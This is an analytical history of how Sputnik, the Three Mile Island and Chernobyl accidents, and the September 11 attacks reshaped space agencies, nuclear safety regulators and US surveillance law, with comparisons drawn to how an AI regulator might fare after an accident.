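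Eisenhower sent the bill to Congress on 2 April, and both chambers passed versions of it in June. The main remaining dispute was over a policy board that Johnson wanted and Eisenhower thought would usurp his authority. They settled it in person on 7 July, when Johnson suggested that the president chair the board. Eisenhower signed the National Aeronautics and Space Act on 29 July, and NASA opened on 1 October.

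The Act put civilians in charge of American space research, except for work tied to weapons or military operations. The administration's draft had listed American prestige and the passing of militarily valuable discoveries to the defence agencies among the programme's goals, and Congress kept both.

### Who gained the money and the engineers

| | Before | After | What it kept or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
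| NACA, then NASA | Over $100m; about 8,000 staff | About $340m; 8,240 staff in October 1958 | Kept its laboratories, lost its governing committee |
| ARPA | Did not exist | About $500m in fiscal 1959; just over $200m in fiscal 1961 | Lost most of its space projects, kept missile defence |
| Research on ballistic missiles | $1,380m in 1957 | $1,349m in 1958 | Stayed with the services |

Both agencies look larger in these figures than they would if only new money were counted. NASA inherited 8,000 of its first 8,240 employees from NACA, and Eisenhower transferred other agencies' space projects to it, along with their funds. ARPA's first full budget included programmes that the military services had already been paying for. But NASA kept growing, and its budget passed $500 million in fiscal 1960, while ARPA's shrank by more than half in two years.

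Nearly all the growth in research and development spending on ballistic missiles came before Sputnik. According to figures Erickson reproduces, this spending rose from $3 million in 1953 to $161 million in 1955 and $1,380 million in 1957, then fell slightly the following year. The effect of the shock is easier to see in production and in later budgets. The administration sped up spending on the Atlas, Titan and Polaris missiles, and approved both the Army's Jupiter and the Air Force's Thor instead of choosing between them as planned. *Sputnik and the Race for Space* estimates that the defence budget rose by about $2 billion because of Sputnik, the Gaither report and Democratic claims of a "missile gap". That was about 5 per cent of military spending, and well short of what the Gaither Committee had wanted.

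ARPA lost its space role as exploration projects went to NASA from October 1958 and most military ones returned to the services over the following year. A defence reorganisation in 1958 also placed ARPA under a new Director of Defense Research and Engineering. Herbert York, previously ARPA's chief scientist, was the first to hold that post. Missile defence and the detection of nuclear tests became ARPA's main work.

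The Army lost the most. NASA wanted both of the Army's space centres, and the Army resisted. It gave up the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California in December 1958 but kept von Braun's team for longer. According to Defense Media Network, McElroy forced a decision in September 1959, partly under York's influence, by asking why the Army was managing a large launch vehicle. The team joined NASA in July 1960. This left the Army with almost no space programme, two and a half years after its engineers had restored American prestige with Explorer I.

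The Air Force did much better, since it kept its long-range missiles and became the leading service in military space, but its supporters still complained. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A New Look at the US Space Effort* (1959) said the line between civilian and military space existed only on paper, and reported Schriever's call to abolish ARPA. The magazine took the Air Force's side, but a Senate subcommittee had also found that the committee meant to coordinate NASA with the Pentagon lacked the authority to do so. NASA still depended on military rockets and launch sites.

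### The education act that was already waiting

The National Defense Education Act of September 1958 is the clearest case of Sputnik opening a policy window for a proposal that was already prepared. Eisenhower had spent two years trying to get federal money for school buildings, but amendments on desegregation had complicated his bills, and after Little Rock he expected to fail again. Marion Folsom, his Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, later recalled that the two of them had decided before Sputnik's launch to switch to mathematics and science teaching. Folsom brought the plan to the cabinet after the launch.

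The administration proposed a four-year programme costing $1.6 billion, with grants for teaching, graduate fellowships and 10,000 scholarships a year for students who could not afford college. Congress passed most of it easily, though the House replaced the scholarships with a loan fund, which Eisenhower preferred. Folsom's recollection dates only the change of emphasis, so some of the details may have been added later. Even so, the Sputnik shock did much more to get the act passed than to shape its contents, which had little to do with satellites. The word "defense" in the title helped to justify a federal role in education that Eisenhower himself was uneasy about.

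The idea behind ARPA also predated Sputnik. In 1954 a House subcommittee recommended a research programme run directly by the Secretary of Defense, but nothing came of it for more than three years. NASA fits the pattern less well. It was built around a 43-year-old organisation, but the plan for a powerful agency under a single head was mostly developed in the winter after Sputnik.

### What restraint followed

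NASA's creation shows that a president can keep a new technology out of military hands after a military scare if he acts quickly and has allies in Congress. It is weak evidence on whether a scare produces restraint. NASA had no power to inspect, limit or forbid what the armed forces did in space. Its job was to explore, and it quickly became the main American competitor in a race for prestige. It was neither a safety institution nor a capability agency in the sense used here. Civilian control did keep much space research open to foreign scientists and denied Roy Johnson the large military programme he had hoped for, but the restraint on spending came from Eisenhower.

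The nuclear powers also showed some restraint on nuclear testing in 1958. On 31 March the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop. Eisenhower proposed that experts first work out whether each side could detect the other's explosions. Scientists from four countries on each side of the Cold War met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. They concluded that a network of about 170 control posts on land, with some ships, could detect and identify most explosions down to about five kilotons, a third of the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The day after the meeting ended, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year once negotiations opened on 31 October, and Britain joined him. The Soviets tested twice more in early November, and then none of the three powers tested until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961.

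Most of the pressure for a moratorium on nuclear testing came from a worldwide campaign that had been growing since 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test spread fallout over Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In 1957, before Sputnik, the Soviet Union and the Western powers had each proposed suspending tests, though the Western offer depended on other disarmament measures. The moratorium would probably have been on the agenda in 1958 even without Sputnik.

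Sputnik changed who advised the president. Lewis Strauss, who had pressed for the hydrogen bomb in 1949, chaired the Atomic Energy Commission and opposed a test ban. In June 1957 he brought the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence to tell Eisenhower that further tests would lead to bombs with almost no fallout. Eisenhower then had few scientists of his own to check such claims. After Sputnik he had Killian's committee, which advised him in the spring of 1958 that a ban would on balance favour the United States because it was ahead in warhead design. That advice made it much easier for him to overrule the commission. Sputnik mainly benefited weapons programmes, but it also gave supporters of a test ban access to the president, which they had lacked in 1949.

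The restraint was also limited. The United States carried out 77 nuclear tests in 1958, more than in any earlier year, many of them rushed to finish before the deadline. A second Geneva conference, on preventing surprise attack, dealt more directly with the fear Sputnik had raised, but it broke up in December 1958 without an agreement. Congress did not create a permanent arms control agency until 1961. In the meantime, new American data had shown that small underground explosions were harder to identify than the Geneva experts had thought. The government assigned ARPA the work of improving detection, on which any lasting ban would depend.

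## How Three Mile Island and Chernobyl strengthened nuclear safety regulators

The United States responded to the Soviet bomb and Sputnik, both achievements of a rival, mainly by trying to build more. The reactor accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, which no enemy caused, both strengthened organizations responsible for safety, though very little of the new authority extended to the plants that made nuclear weapons.

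### What failed at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators of a reactor near Middletown, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, but its core still needed cooling. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape as steam. Instruments in the control room indicated that the valve had closed. Another gauge misled the operators into thinking the system was overfilling, so they cut back the emergency water supply. The core overheated and about half of it melted, although investigators did not establish this until the late 1980s.

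The Three Mile Island plant released very little dangerous radiation. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the two million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, and studies found no detectable effects on health. The accident still caused alarm. The NRC, which Congress had created in 1974 when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, spent a weekend worrying that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might explode, which was impossible because the bubble contained no free oxygen. About 140,000 people left the area.

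President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission of inquiry led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College. The White House deliberately chose members without strong views for or against nuclear power. In October 1979 the commission concluded that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident. It blamed poor training, confusing control rooms and a preoccupation with the safety of machinery at the expense of the people running it. A similar sequence of events had begun at an Ohio reactor in 1977, but an operator closed a valve in time. Neither the NRC nor the company that built both reactors had effectively warned other plants.

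The Kemeny Commission criticised the regulator just as harshly, finding that the NRC had sometimes "erred on the side of the industry's convenience" and could not ensure an acceptable level of safety with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes. It wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners. According to *Three Mile Island*, a history of the accident by the NRC's historian, J. Samuel Walker, Carter refused because his advisers thought a single head would make safety decisions more political and because the idea had no support among key members of Congress. He instead replaced the chairman and asked for the post to have stronger powers. The NRC came out of the inquiry with more work and more authority.

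### What the NRC gained

The NRC temporarily stopped issuing construction permits and operating licences while it worked out what to change. Carter supported the pause but urged the agency to end it within six months, because oil prices were rising and he did not think the country could give up nuclear power. The Kemeny Commission had considered recommending a moratorium on new construction permits, but the proposal narrowly failed to win a majority.

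The lasting changes were in the rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required better instruments, more realistic simulator training, and stricter examinations for operators. It expanded its 1977 programme of stationing inspectors at power plants, and each plant eventually had at least two. It also set up a separate enforcement office, according to the NRC's *The Status of Recommendations of the President's Commission* (1989). The agency was reviewing its own progress, but outsiders can easily count inspectors and offices.

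The NRC's legal powers also grew. In October 1979 it fined Three Mile Island's operator a record $155,000 for violations, a penalty that would have been $725,000 without a legal cap. The following year Congress passed an authorisation act that raised the maximum penalty for a single violation from $5,000 to $100,000. The House approved the act's final text by 386 votes to 9, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. In August 1980 the NRC ruled that no new plant could have an operating licence without a satisfactory emergency plan. Such plans depended on state and local officials, so the rule gave those officials something close to a veto. The county and the state refused to help plan an evacuation for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and it never operated commercially.

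After the Three Mile Island (TMI) accident, the US nuclear regulator quickly received more money and staff. In September the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1979) told the White House budget office that its requests were "predominantly influenced by TMI". Congress had already provided 146 posts for resident inspectors and another 100 to prevent delays in reactor licensing while other staff worked on the accident. The NRC had 2,841 permanent staff at the end of fiscal 1979 and planned to have 3,390 two years later, an increase of 19 per cent.

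| Fiscal year | NRC budget | In 1979 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | $327m | $327m |
| 1980 (estimate) | $417m | $368m |
| 1981 (request) | $468m | $374m |
| 1982 | $466m | $350m |
| 1983 | $465m | $339m |
| 1984 (estimate) | $468m | $327m |

The first three budget figures come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 1981* (1980), and the others from its requests for fiscal 1984 and fiscal 1985. The right-hand column adjusts them for US consumer price inflation. The budget grew by about 15 per cent in real terms in two years, but by 1984 inflation had cancelled the gain. Half of the planned increase between 1979 and 1981 was for research, much of it on questions the accident had raised, so some decline was to be expected once that work was done.

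The rules and inspectors lasted much longer than the extra money. This supports Higgs's argument that spending is a poor measure of a government's power. In 2018 the NRC still had the equivalent of 3,396 full-time staff, according to the trade publication RadWaste Monitor. The agency faced a more serious challenge in May 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered it to reorganise, reduce its staff and decide applications for new reactors within 18 months.

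### Why the companies agreed to inspect each other

The electric utilities that owned nuclear plants also created their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It opened in January 1980 with an annual budget of $11 million from the utilities and plans for a staff of 200. INPO sets operating standards, sends teams to inspect each plant, and rates it. It does not publish the ratings, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. Walker quotes a description of this method as "management by embarrassment". The industry's mutual insurer also takes the ratings into account when setting premiums.

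The companies had two reasons to accept this. A serious accident at the worst-run plant could ruin the owners of the best-run one, because the public and the regulator would blame nuclear power in general. Utility executives also wanted to reduce what they called the "intrusion of government and prescriptive regulation into our management", and good private inspections made further NRC inspections harder to justify.

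INPO probably worked as well as it did because the NRC backed it. In 1987 investigators discovered that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania routinely slept on duty. The NRC shut the plant for two years, and INPO pressed the owner's board into replacing its top managers. A private body without a regulator's backing would have had much less leverage. INPO also benefited from the fact that most utilities at the time were local monopolies, which could share their mistakes with one another without losing customers. AI companies compete for the same customers, so they could not count on this.

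### How Chernobyl produced two treaties in five months

Three Mile Island led to no treaty. The harm stayed in Pennsylvania, and the inquiries found faults that American authorities could fix themselves. Other governments studied the reports and revised their training and emergency plans. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, began sending teams of experts to review plant safety in countries that invited them.

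Chernobyl was different because its fallout crossed borders, reaching Scandinavia and Germany. A reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days. Workers at the Forsmark power station in Sweden detected abnormal radiation on 28 April, and Moscow admitted the accident only after Swedish officials demanded an explanation. The authorities evacuated about 116,000 people that year and later resettled more than 200,000 others. No treaty had clearly obliged the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours.

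On 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, the IAEA's member states adopted two conventions. One requires a government to promptly notify other countries of an accident whose radiation may cross a border and affect their safety. The other sets up a system for requesting and providing help. Government experts had drafted both texts in about four weeks that summer.

The negotiators could work so fast because the IAEA already existed. The Soviet Union was a member and knew its procedures, but might well have refused to attend a conference called by a Western government. Other existing bodies were less suitable, because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council and did not belong to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the group of Western industrial economies. The IAEA employed both nuclear engineers and lawyers who could draft treaties.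 It had also published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on exchanging information about accidents in 1985, so the proposals were ready before the crisis, as Kingdon's theory would predict.

The conventions were also easy to accept because they did not punish the Soviet Union, close any reactor or allow the IAEA to inspect one without permission. The duty to notify covers military reactors as well as civil ones, but not accidents with nuclear weapons, which governments may report if they choose. Chernobyl quickly led to binding international law on warning and assistance, but countries did not adopt a general convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994.

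In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima, Japan. The accident received the same top rating on the international scale as Chernobyl, but this time the IAEA's members adopted only a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed amending the 1994 convention to set stricter requirements for preventing and limiting radioactive releases, but in 2015 governments adopted a declaration instead.

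The IAEA existed in both 1986 and 2011, so its existence cannot explain this difference. In 1986 international law had an obvious gap, which governments could fill cheaply with conventions on accident notification and assistance. By 2011 those conventions were in force, and the remaining proposals would have cost money or allowed outsiders to judge a country's plants. Most of the damage in 2011 was also in Japan, and other governments could reassure themselves that their own reactors faced no tsunami risk. Japan did much more, replacing its discredited nuclear regulator in 2012.

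### What reached the weapons plants

The NRC's authority did not cover the reactors and factories that produced material for American nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy owned these and was responsible for both their production and their safety. Chernobyl drew attention to one of them, the N Reactor at the Hanford site in Washington State. Like the Soviet reactor, it used graphite to sustain the nuclear reaction and lacked the kind of containment building that had protected people near Three Mile Island. It made plutonium for weapons, and its steam also powered a civilian generating station.

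The Department of Energy commissioned safety reviews after Chernobyl and shut down the N Reactor for improvements in January 1987. The accident probably explains the timing of the shutdown, but the department decided a year later not to restart the reactor because military demand had declined and the country already had enough plutonium. Nobody outside the department had the power to order either step.

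In September 1988, Congress created an outside body, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Offenhauer, 2009), a history that the Library of Congress prepared for the Board, describes Chernobyl as one of several causes. Other causes were the slowing arms race, which weakened the case for secrecy and for putting production ahead of safety, and emerging news of the environmental damage and safety problems that had accumulated at the ageing plants. By then, Congress was mostly arguing about how much power the new body should have.

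The resulting body, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, advises the Secretary of Energy. Its five members, all experts in nuclear safety, can investigate accidents, hold hearings, issue subpoenas and review the designs of new facilities. The Board can also send the Secretary formal recommendations, which the Secretary must answer within a fixed time but may reject. If it finds an imminent or severe threat to the public, the President makes the decision instead. The Board cannot license a plant, fine a contractor or shut anything down, and the law excludes the safety of the weapons themselves from its work. The Secretary remains both "operator and regulator", according to the Board's *Our Mission and History*.

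Congress withheld those powers on purpose. Policymakers feared that full regulation would delay weapons production so much that it would amount to "unilateral disarmament". They also thought the public would stop supporting nuclear deterrence if the plants kept alarming people nearby, so safety oversight was partly a way to keep the weapons programme going.

Offenhauer reports that successive Secretaries accepted every formal recommendation the Board made in its first twenty years. That is an impressive record for a body that could only advise, and it suggests that a duty to reply publicly to respected experts can be hard to evade. But the record leaves out any recommendations the Board withheld because it expected a refusal. The Board's early years also coincided with the end of the Cold War, when the country gave up unusually little by stopping a plant, and the Board has never had to press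 for a shutdown during an arms race.

### Falling orders, higher costs and continuing weapons work

American nuclear power was in trouble well before Three Mile Island. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and construction costs were rising. Utilities never finished any of the reactors they ordered between 1975 and 1978. The accident therefore only partly explains why the industry stopped growing. The slump may also have made regulation easier, since companies with few new orders had less to lose from a pause in licensing. Regulation after an accident in a booming industry, as AI is now, would probably meet more resistance.

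The stricter rules significantly raised the cost of building and running plants. By early 1985 utilities had cancelled 28 plants, some of them nearly complete. Walker attributes the cancellations to the new rules combined with high interest rates, public protests and shoddy construction, and it is hard to say how many the rules caused. If coal replaced some of the missing electricity, the resulting air pollution may have harmed more people than the accident did. But the surviving plants became more reliable as well as safer. They produced power 50–60 per cent of the time in the 1970s and about 70 per cent a decade later. Emergency shutdowns and workers' exposure to radiation also fell after the mid-1980s.

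Neither accident did much to restrain nuclear weapons. The United States kept testing them until 1992, and the cuts in American and Soviet arsenals that began in the late 1980s resulted much more from the end of the Cold War than from concerns about reactor safety. The accidents show that a regulator can gain power after a disaster when this does not threaten a military programme.

### Civil reactors and AI models

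Regulating civilian technology without affecting the military is harder with AI than it was with nuclear power. The NRC could stop licensing civil reactors without affecting weapons production, because separate plants under a separate department made the material for weapons. AI companies sell the same models, or close variants of them, to civilian and military customers. A regulator that delayed a model for safety reasons could delay it for the armed forces too, unless the law exempted them. Defence officials would then have a reason to oppose the regulator or to demand a say in its decisions.

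The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board may therefore be a better guide than the NRC to what Congress would create after an AI accident. Congress gave the board's outside experts the right to inspect, criticise and receive a reply, but not to stop production, even though there was no enemy to blame and the Cold War was ending. The N Reactor is the closest parallel because it produced both plutonium for weapons and electricity for the grid. It closed permanently only when the government no longer wanted its plutonium, and governments are unlikely to decide that they have enough AI.

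When the valve stuck at Three Mile Island, the NRC already had more than 2,500 staff and the legal power to refuse a licence. Congress has created no licensing agency for AI, so after an accident it would have to set one up while defence and intelligence agencies with existing budgets and staff offered to take on the work.

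## How September 11 expanded surveillance, and what became of the checks on it

On 11 September 2001 al-Qaeda hijackers crashed four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. The American government responded by giving its intelligence agencies and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) wide new surveillance powers. The hijackers had used no new technology, so no regulator stood to gain as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had after Three Mile Island. The checks on the new powers were courts, expiry dates in the laws and, from 2004, a small privacy board. The attacks were twenty-five years ago, long enough to see which of the powers lasted.

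### The surveillance law that came out of a scandal

Many of the limits that Congress loosened in 2001 dated from the 1970s. In December 1974 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had spied on opponents of the Vietnam War inside the United States. The Senate set up an inquiry under Frank Church. The Church Committee found that the NSA and its predecessors had received copies of Americans' international telegrams for three decades, and that the CIA had opened their letters. It also found that the FBI had secretly worked to break up lawful political groups and sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he took as urging him to kill himself.

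Both houses of Congress then created permanent intelligence committees, and in 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which the Senate approved by 95 votes to 1. The act generally requires the government to show a special court probable cause to believe that its target is a foreign power or an agent of one, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains.

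This scandal led to restraint partly because the agencies had caused it, so they could hardly propose more surveillance as the solution. The presidency was also unusually weak after Watergate, and no recent attack had frightened the public. Even so, the law took nearly four years. It also helped the agencies, since a court order gave their staff legal protection. The court sat in secret, heard only the government's side and rejected almost no requests in its first two decades.

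### Old proposals in a new bill

The Justice Department sent Congress a draft anti-terrorism bill eight days after the attacks. Few of its ideas were new:

- Internet monitoring. In 2000 the Clinton administration had proposed extending the rules for recording dialled telephone numbers to internet traffic. The Senate adopted a version on 13 September 2001, before the Justice Department's draft arrived.
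- Roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from one telephone to the next. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the Clinton administration asked Congress to make these easier to obtain in criminal cases, and Congress left the change out of its 1996 anti-terrorism law. The new bill allowed them in intelligence cases.
- Business records. Since 1998 the FBI had been able to get a secret order for the records of four kinds of business, such as hotels and car-rental firms.
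- Money laundering. A bill to give the Treasury more power over foreign banks had stalled in 2000.

The administration's draft would have let it detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without charge, but Congress limited this to seven days. The House Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a narrower bill, much of which would have expired after two years, but the House leadership replaced it with a text close to the Senate's. By then, letters containing anthrax had disrupted work at the Capitol. The House passed the final bill by 357 votes to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1. President George W. Bush signed it as the USA Patriot Act on 26 October, 45 days after the attacks.

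The speed fits Kingdon's account of policy windows well. Opponents of these powers had kept them out of bills in the 1990s but had not prepared an alternative for when Congress would feel obliged to pass something.

### What the Patriot Act changed

Section 215 let the FBI ask the FISA court to order any business or organisation to hand over "any tangible things". Under the 1998 law, the FBI had needed specific facts suggesting that the records belonged to a foreign agent. Now it only had to state that it wanted them for an authorised investigation of terrorism or spying. Librarians campaigned against the section because it covered borrowing records, but its most important use was the bulk collection of phone records, which almost nobody outside the government had foreseen.

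National security letters are demands for telephone, bank and credit records that the FBI issues without asking a judge. The Patriot Act removed the need to link the records to a suspected foreign agent and let the heads of FBI field offices sign the letters. According to the Justice Department's inspector general, the number of requests rose from about 8,500 in 2000 to more than 56,000 in 2004. The inspector general found in 2007 that the FBI had undercounted the requests and broken its own rules.

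Changing a few words in FISA had just as large an effect. The law had allowed a wiretap when gathering foreign intelligence was "the purpose". Courts took this to mean the primary purpose, because otherwise prosecutors could use FISA to avoid the stricter rules for criminal wiretaps. The Justice Department therefore kept intelligence investigators and prosecutors apart, a separation officials called "the wall". The Patriot Act required only that foreign intelligence be "a significant purpose". In 2002 the FISA court tried to keep part of the wall. The government won its appeal to a review court that had existed since 1978 but had never heard a case.

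The wall between intelligence and criminal investigations had done damage. In August 2001, FBI headquarters kept a criminal investigator out of the search for one of the future hijackers. But the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, concluded that staff had misunderstood the rules, which did not require the investigator's exclusion. Better training might have solved that problem without a change in the law.

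### The secret programme

On 4 October 2001, while Congress was still debating the Patriot Act, Bush secretly authorised the NSA to go further than the act would allow. The programme, code-named Stellarwind, had two main parts. The NSA listened to international calls and read international emails when it believed one party had links to al-Qaeda, even if the other was in the United States. It also collected bulk records of who had phoned or emailed whom, including the records of vast numbers of Americans under no suspicion. The NSA did both without the court orders that FISA seemed to require.

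The administration could have asked Congress for these powers when Congress was unusually willing to grant new ones. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales later said that members of Congress had advised against asking, because a bill would be difficult or impossible to pass. If they were right, the secret programme went beyond what Congress would have approved even in the fear that followed the attacks.

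The strongest early check came from inside the Justice Department. In March 2004 its lawyers concluded that part of the programme was illegal and refused to approve it. Bush renewed it anyway, then changed it when the head of the FBI and several senior Justice Department officials prepared to resign. He stopped the bulk collection of email records, but it resumed four months later under a FISA court order. In 2006 the court also approved the bulk collection of telephone records under section 215. It accepted the argument that practically all American call records were relevant to terrorism investigations because the NSA needed the whole collection to find the few that mattered.

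### The money and the new departments

The government rarely published its total spending on intelligence before 2007, when Congress began to require the release of the main figure. The totals that exist show a large increase, a partial fall and then renewed growth:

| Fiscal year | Intelligence spending | In 2010 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | $26.7bn | $35.7bn |
| 2010 | $80.1bn | $80.1bn |
| 2015 | $66.8bn | $61.5bn |
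| 2024 | $106.3bn | $73.9bn |

Adjusted for consumer prices (right-hand column), spending more than doubled between 1998 and 2010, and at its later low point in 2015 it was still about 70 per cent above the 1998 level. The attacks do not explain all of this. The government published no total for the three years before them, so the earlier trend is uncertain, and the accounting categories have changed since 1998. Much of the rise and most of the fall came from military intelligence, which grew and shrank with the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The war in Afghanistan followed directly from the attacks, but invading Iraq was a separate decision.

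Two large reorganisations took much less power from existing agencies than their supporters had hoped. In early 2001 a commission on national security had recommended a single agency for homeland security. Bush resisted, preferring a coordinator in the White House, but changed his mind in June 2002. The Department of Homeland Security opened in 2003 with 22 existing agencies and about 180,000 staff. The law that created it made it responsible for analysing intelligence about terrorist threats to the country. Two months after signing that law, Bush announced that a new centre under the head of the CIA would bring this intelligence together instead. The FBI and the CIA stayed outside the department, which depended on them for much of its information.

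The second reorganisation followed the 9/11 Commission's report of July 2004. The commission wanted one person to control the budgets and senior appointments of all the intelligence agencies, most of whose money went through the Defense Department. Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence that December, after the Pentagon's allies in the House had delayed and weakened the bill. The law protected the authority of existing department heads, and the NSA stayed in the Defense Department. The amount the director could move out of any one agency in a year had to be under both $150 million and 5 per cent of that agency's intelligence budget. In 2009 Dennis Blair, the third director, tried to choose some of the senior American intelligence representatives abroad, but the CIA opposed him and won.

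By 2026 the intelligence director's office was shrinking. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Senate confirms Clayton as Trump's next intelligence director*, describes repeated staff cuts under Bill Pulte, who ran the office briefly that summer. A new coordinating body is apparently easy to create after a disaster, but the agencies it is meant to coordinate keep their staff, budgets and supporters in Congress, and they can wait until attention moves on. The same could happen to an AI regulator if its authority overlapped with the Pentagon's.

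### Expiry dates and a weak privacy board

The main restraint that Congress built into the Patriot Act was a sunset clause, under which sixteen provisions would expire at the end of 2005 unless Congress renewed them. Dick Armey, the Republican leader in the House, had insisted on it. The clause covered section 215 and the "significant purpose" test, but not the looser rules for national security letters.

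The Patriot Act's sunset clause achieved little when the deadline came. On 16 December 2005 the *New York Times* revealed that the NSA had been eavesdropping without warrants, and the same day senators blocked the act's renewal. Three months later Congress made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent and extended the other two, section 215 and roving wiretaps, for four years with some added safeguards. An expiry date forces Congress to vote again, but if most members still support the agencies, the vote only gives the power a firmer legal basis.

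The 9/11 Commission had also proposed a body to oversee the government's new powers. Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in 2004, three years after the Patriot Act, but placed it inside the president's office, and the president could remove its members at will. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), the White House made more than 200 changes to the board's first annual report and deleted a passage on anti-terrorism programmes that intelligence officials had called potentially problematic. One member, Lanny Davis, resigned and told Congress that independent oversight was impossible for people "treated as if" they worked for the White House.

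In August 2007 Congress made the privacy board an independent agency with five Senate-confirmed members, no more than three from one party, serving six-year terms. It again refused the board the power to issue subpoenas. The board can ask the Attorney General to subpoena a person outside the government, but the Attorney General can refuse if he explains why. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, by contrast, can issue its own subpoenas. The privacy board needs three members for a quorum. After the reform it had no members until 2012, and its first full-time chairman took office in May 2013.

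### How exposure led to legal authority in 2008

After the *New York Times* exposed the eavesdropping, Congress made most of it legal. A temporary 2007 act expired after six months, and the FISA Amendments Act followed in July 2008. Section 702 of that act still governs the largest part of the surveillance system. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) describes the 2008 act as writing parts of Stellarwind into law.

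Section 702 lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit their procedures for choosing targets and handling the data, and the FISA court approves them or demands changes. The agencies may not target Americans, but they inevitably collect the messages of Americans who are in touch with a target. The FBI can search the collection for an American's name without a warrant.

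The act put surveillance that the president had run alone under the supervision of Congress and the court. It also required the agencies to get a court order to target Americans abroad, which previously had required only the Attorney General's approval. But it protected the telephone companies from lawsuits over their earlier help. Section 702 was more restrictive than Stellarwind, but it allowed far more surveillance than the law had in 2000.

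This is a difficult case for the view that scandals about the agencies produce restraint. The *New York Times* report was as serious as Hersh's in 1974. But in 2005 the country was fighting two wars, the public still feared another attack, and the government could argue that the secret programme was protecting people. The outcomes probably differed more because of how afraid voters were than because of what the agencies had done.

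### What changed after Snowden

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents showing that the agency was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk under section 215. The privacy board had only just acquired a chairman. Its report of January 2014 was its most effective work. The board had access to the classified files and could not find one case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. A majority of its members also concluded that section 215 did not authorise the programme. In May 2015 a federal appeals court reached the same conclusion, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia notes.

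Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June 2015. The Republican leader in the Senate wanted to renew it unchanged but lacked the votes, so Congress had to either reform it or let it expire. It lapsed for about a day before Congress passed the USA Freedom Act. Under the act, telephone companies would keep the records, and the NSA could ask for them only with a specific search term, such as a suspect's number. The act also let the FISA court hear from outside lawyers who could argue against the government, and required the government to publish the court's important opinions, at least in summary.

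The new telephone programme did not last either. In 2016 it still collected about 151 million records from orders on 42 targets, because the law also covered the contacts of a target's contacts. The NSA closed the programme in early 2019, after finding that companies had sent it records it had no right to hold. The privacy board later reported that the programme had cost $100 million over four years and led to one significant investigation.

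The rest of section 215's wider powers lapsed on 15 March 2020, along with the roving wiretaps. Both chambers of Congress had passed bills to renew them, but the texts differed. President Donald Trump then threatened a veto because he was angry about the FBI's wiretapping of Carter Page, a former adviser to his 2016 campaign. An inspector general had found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications for those wiretaps. The powers ended because left-wing and right-wing critics of the agencies both opposed them, for different reasons. The FBI went back to the narrower business-records law of 1998, but it could still use national security letters and grand jury subpoenas to get much of what it wanted.

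### Section 702 and the oversight board in 2026

Section 702 remained almost unchanged after the Snowden disclosures of 2013. Congress had renewed it in 2012, and did so again in 2018 and 2024. In 2024, an amendment requiring a warrant for searches about Americans failed in the House in a 212–212 tie. The 2024 act widened the range of companies that must help with collection, but it also tightened the FBI's rules and renewed Section 702 for only two years.

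Those two years ended in April 2026. Guariglia (2026) recounts in *Keep Pushing* that members of both parties held out for a warrant requirement and Congress could agree only on a ten-day extension. A further extension ran to 12 June. Shortly before that deadline, Trump chose Pulte, a housing finance official and political loyalist, to lead the intelligence director's office temporarily. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Democratic support for renewal collapsed. Some hard-line Republicans already opposed the programme. The House voted down an extension on 11 June, and section 702 lapsed for the first time since 2008.

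The surveillance continued because a transition clause keeps the FISA court's approvals in force until they expire, even if the statute lapses first. The court had approved the year's procedures on 17 March 2026, so collection can go on until 17 March 2027. Companies cannot easily refuse to cooperate. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that wants a warrant requirement, points out that Yahoo tried to refuse during a similar gap in 2008 and lost. After the approval expires, the government would generally need a separate order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

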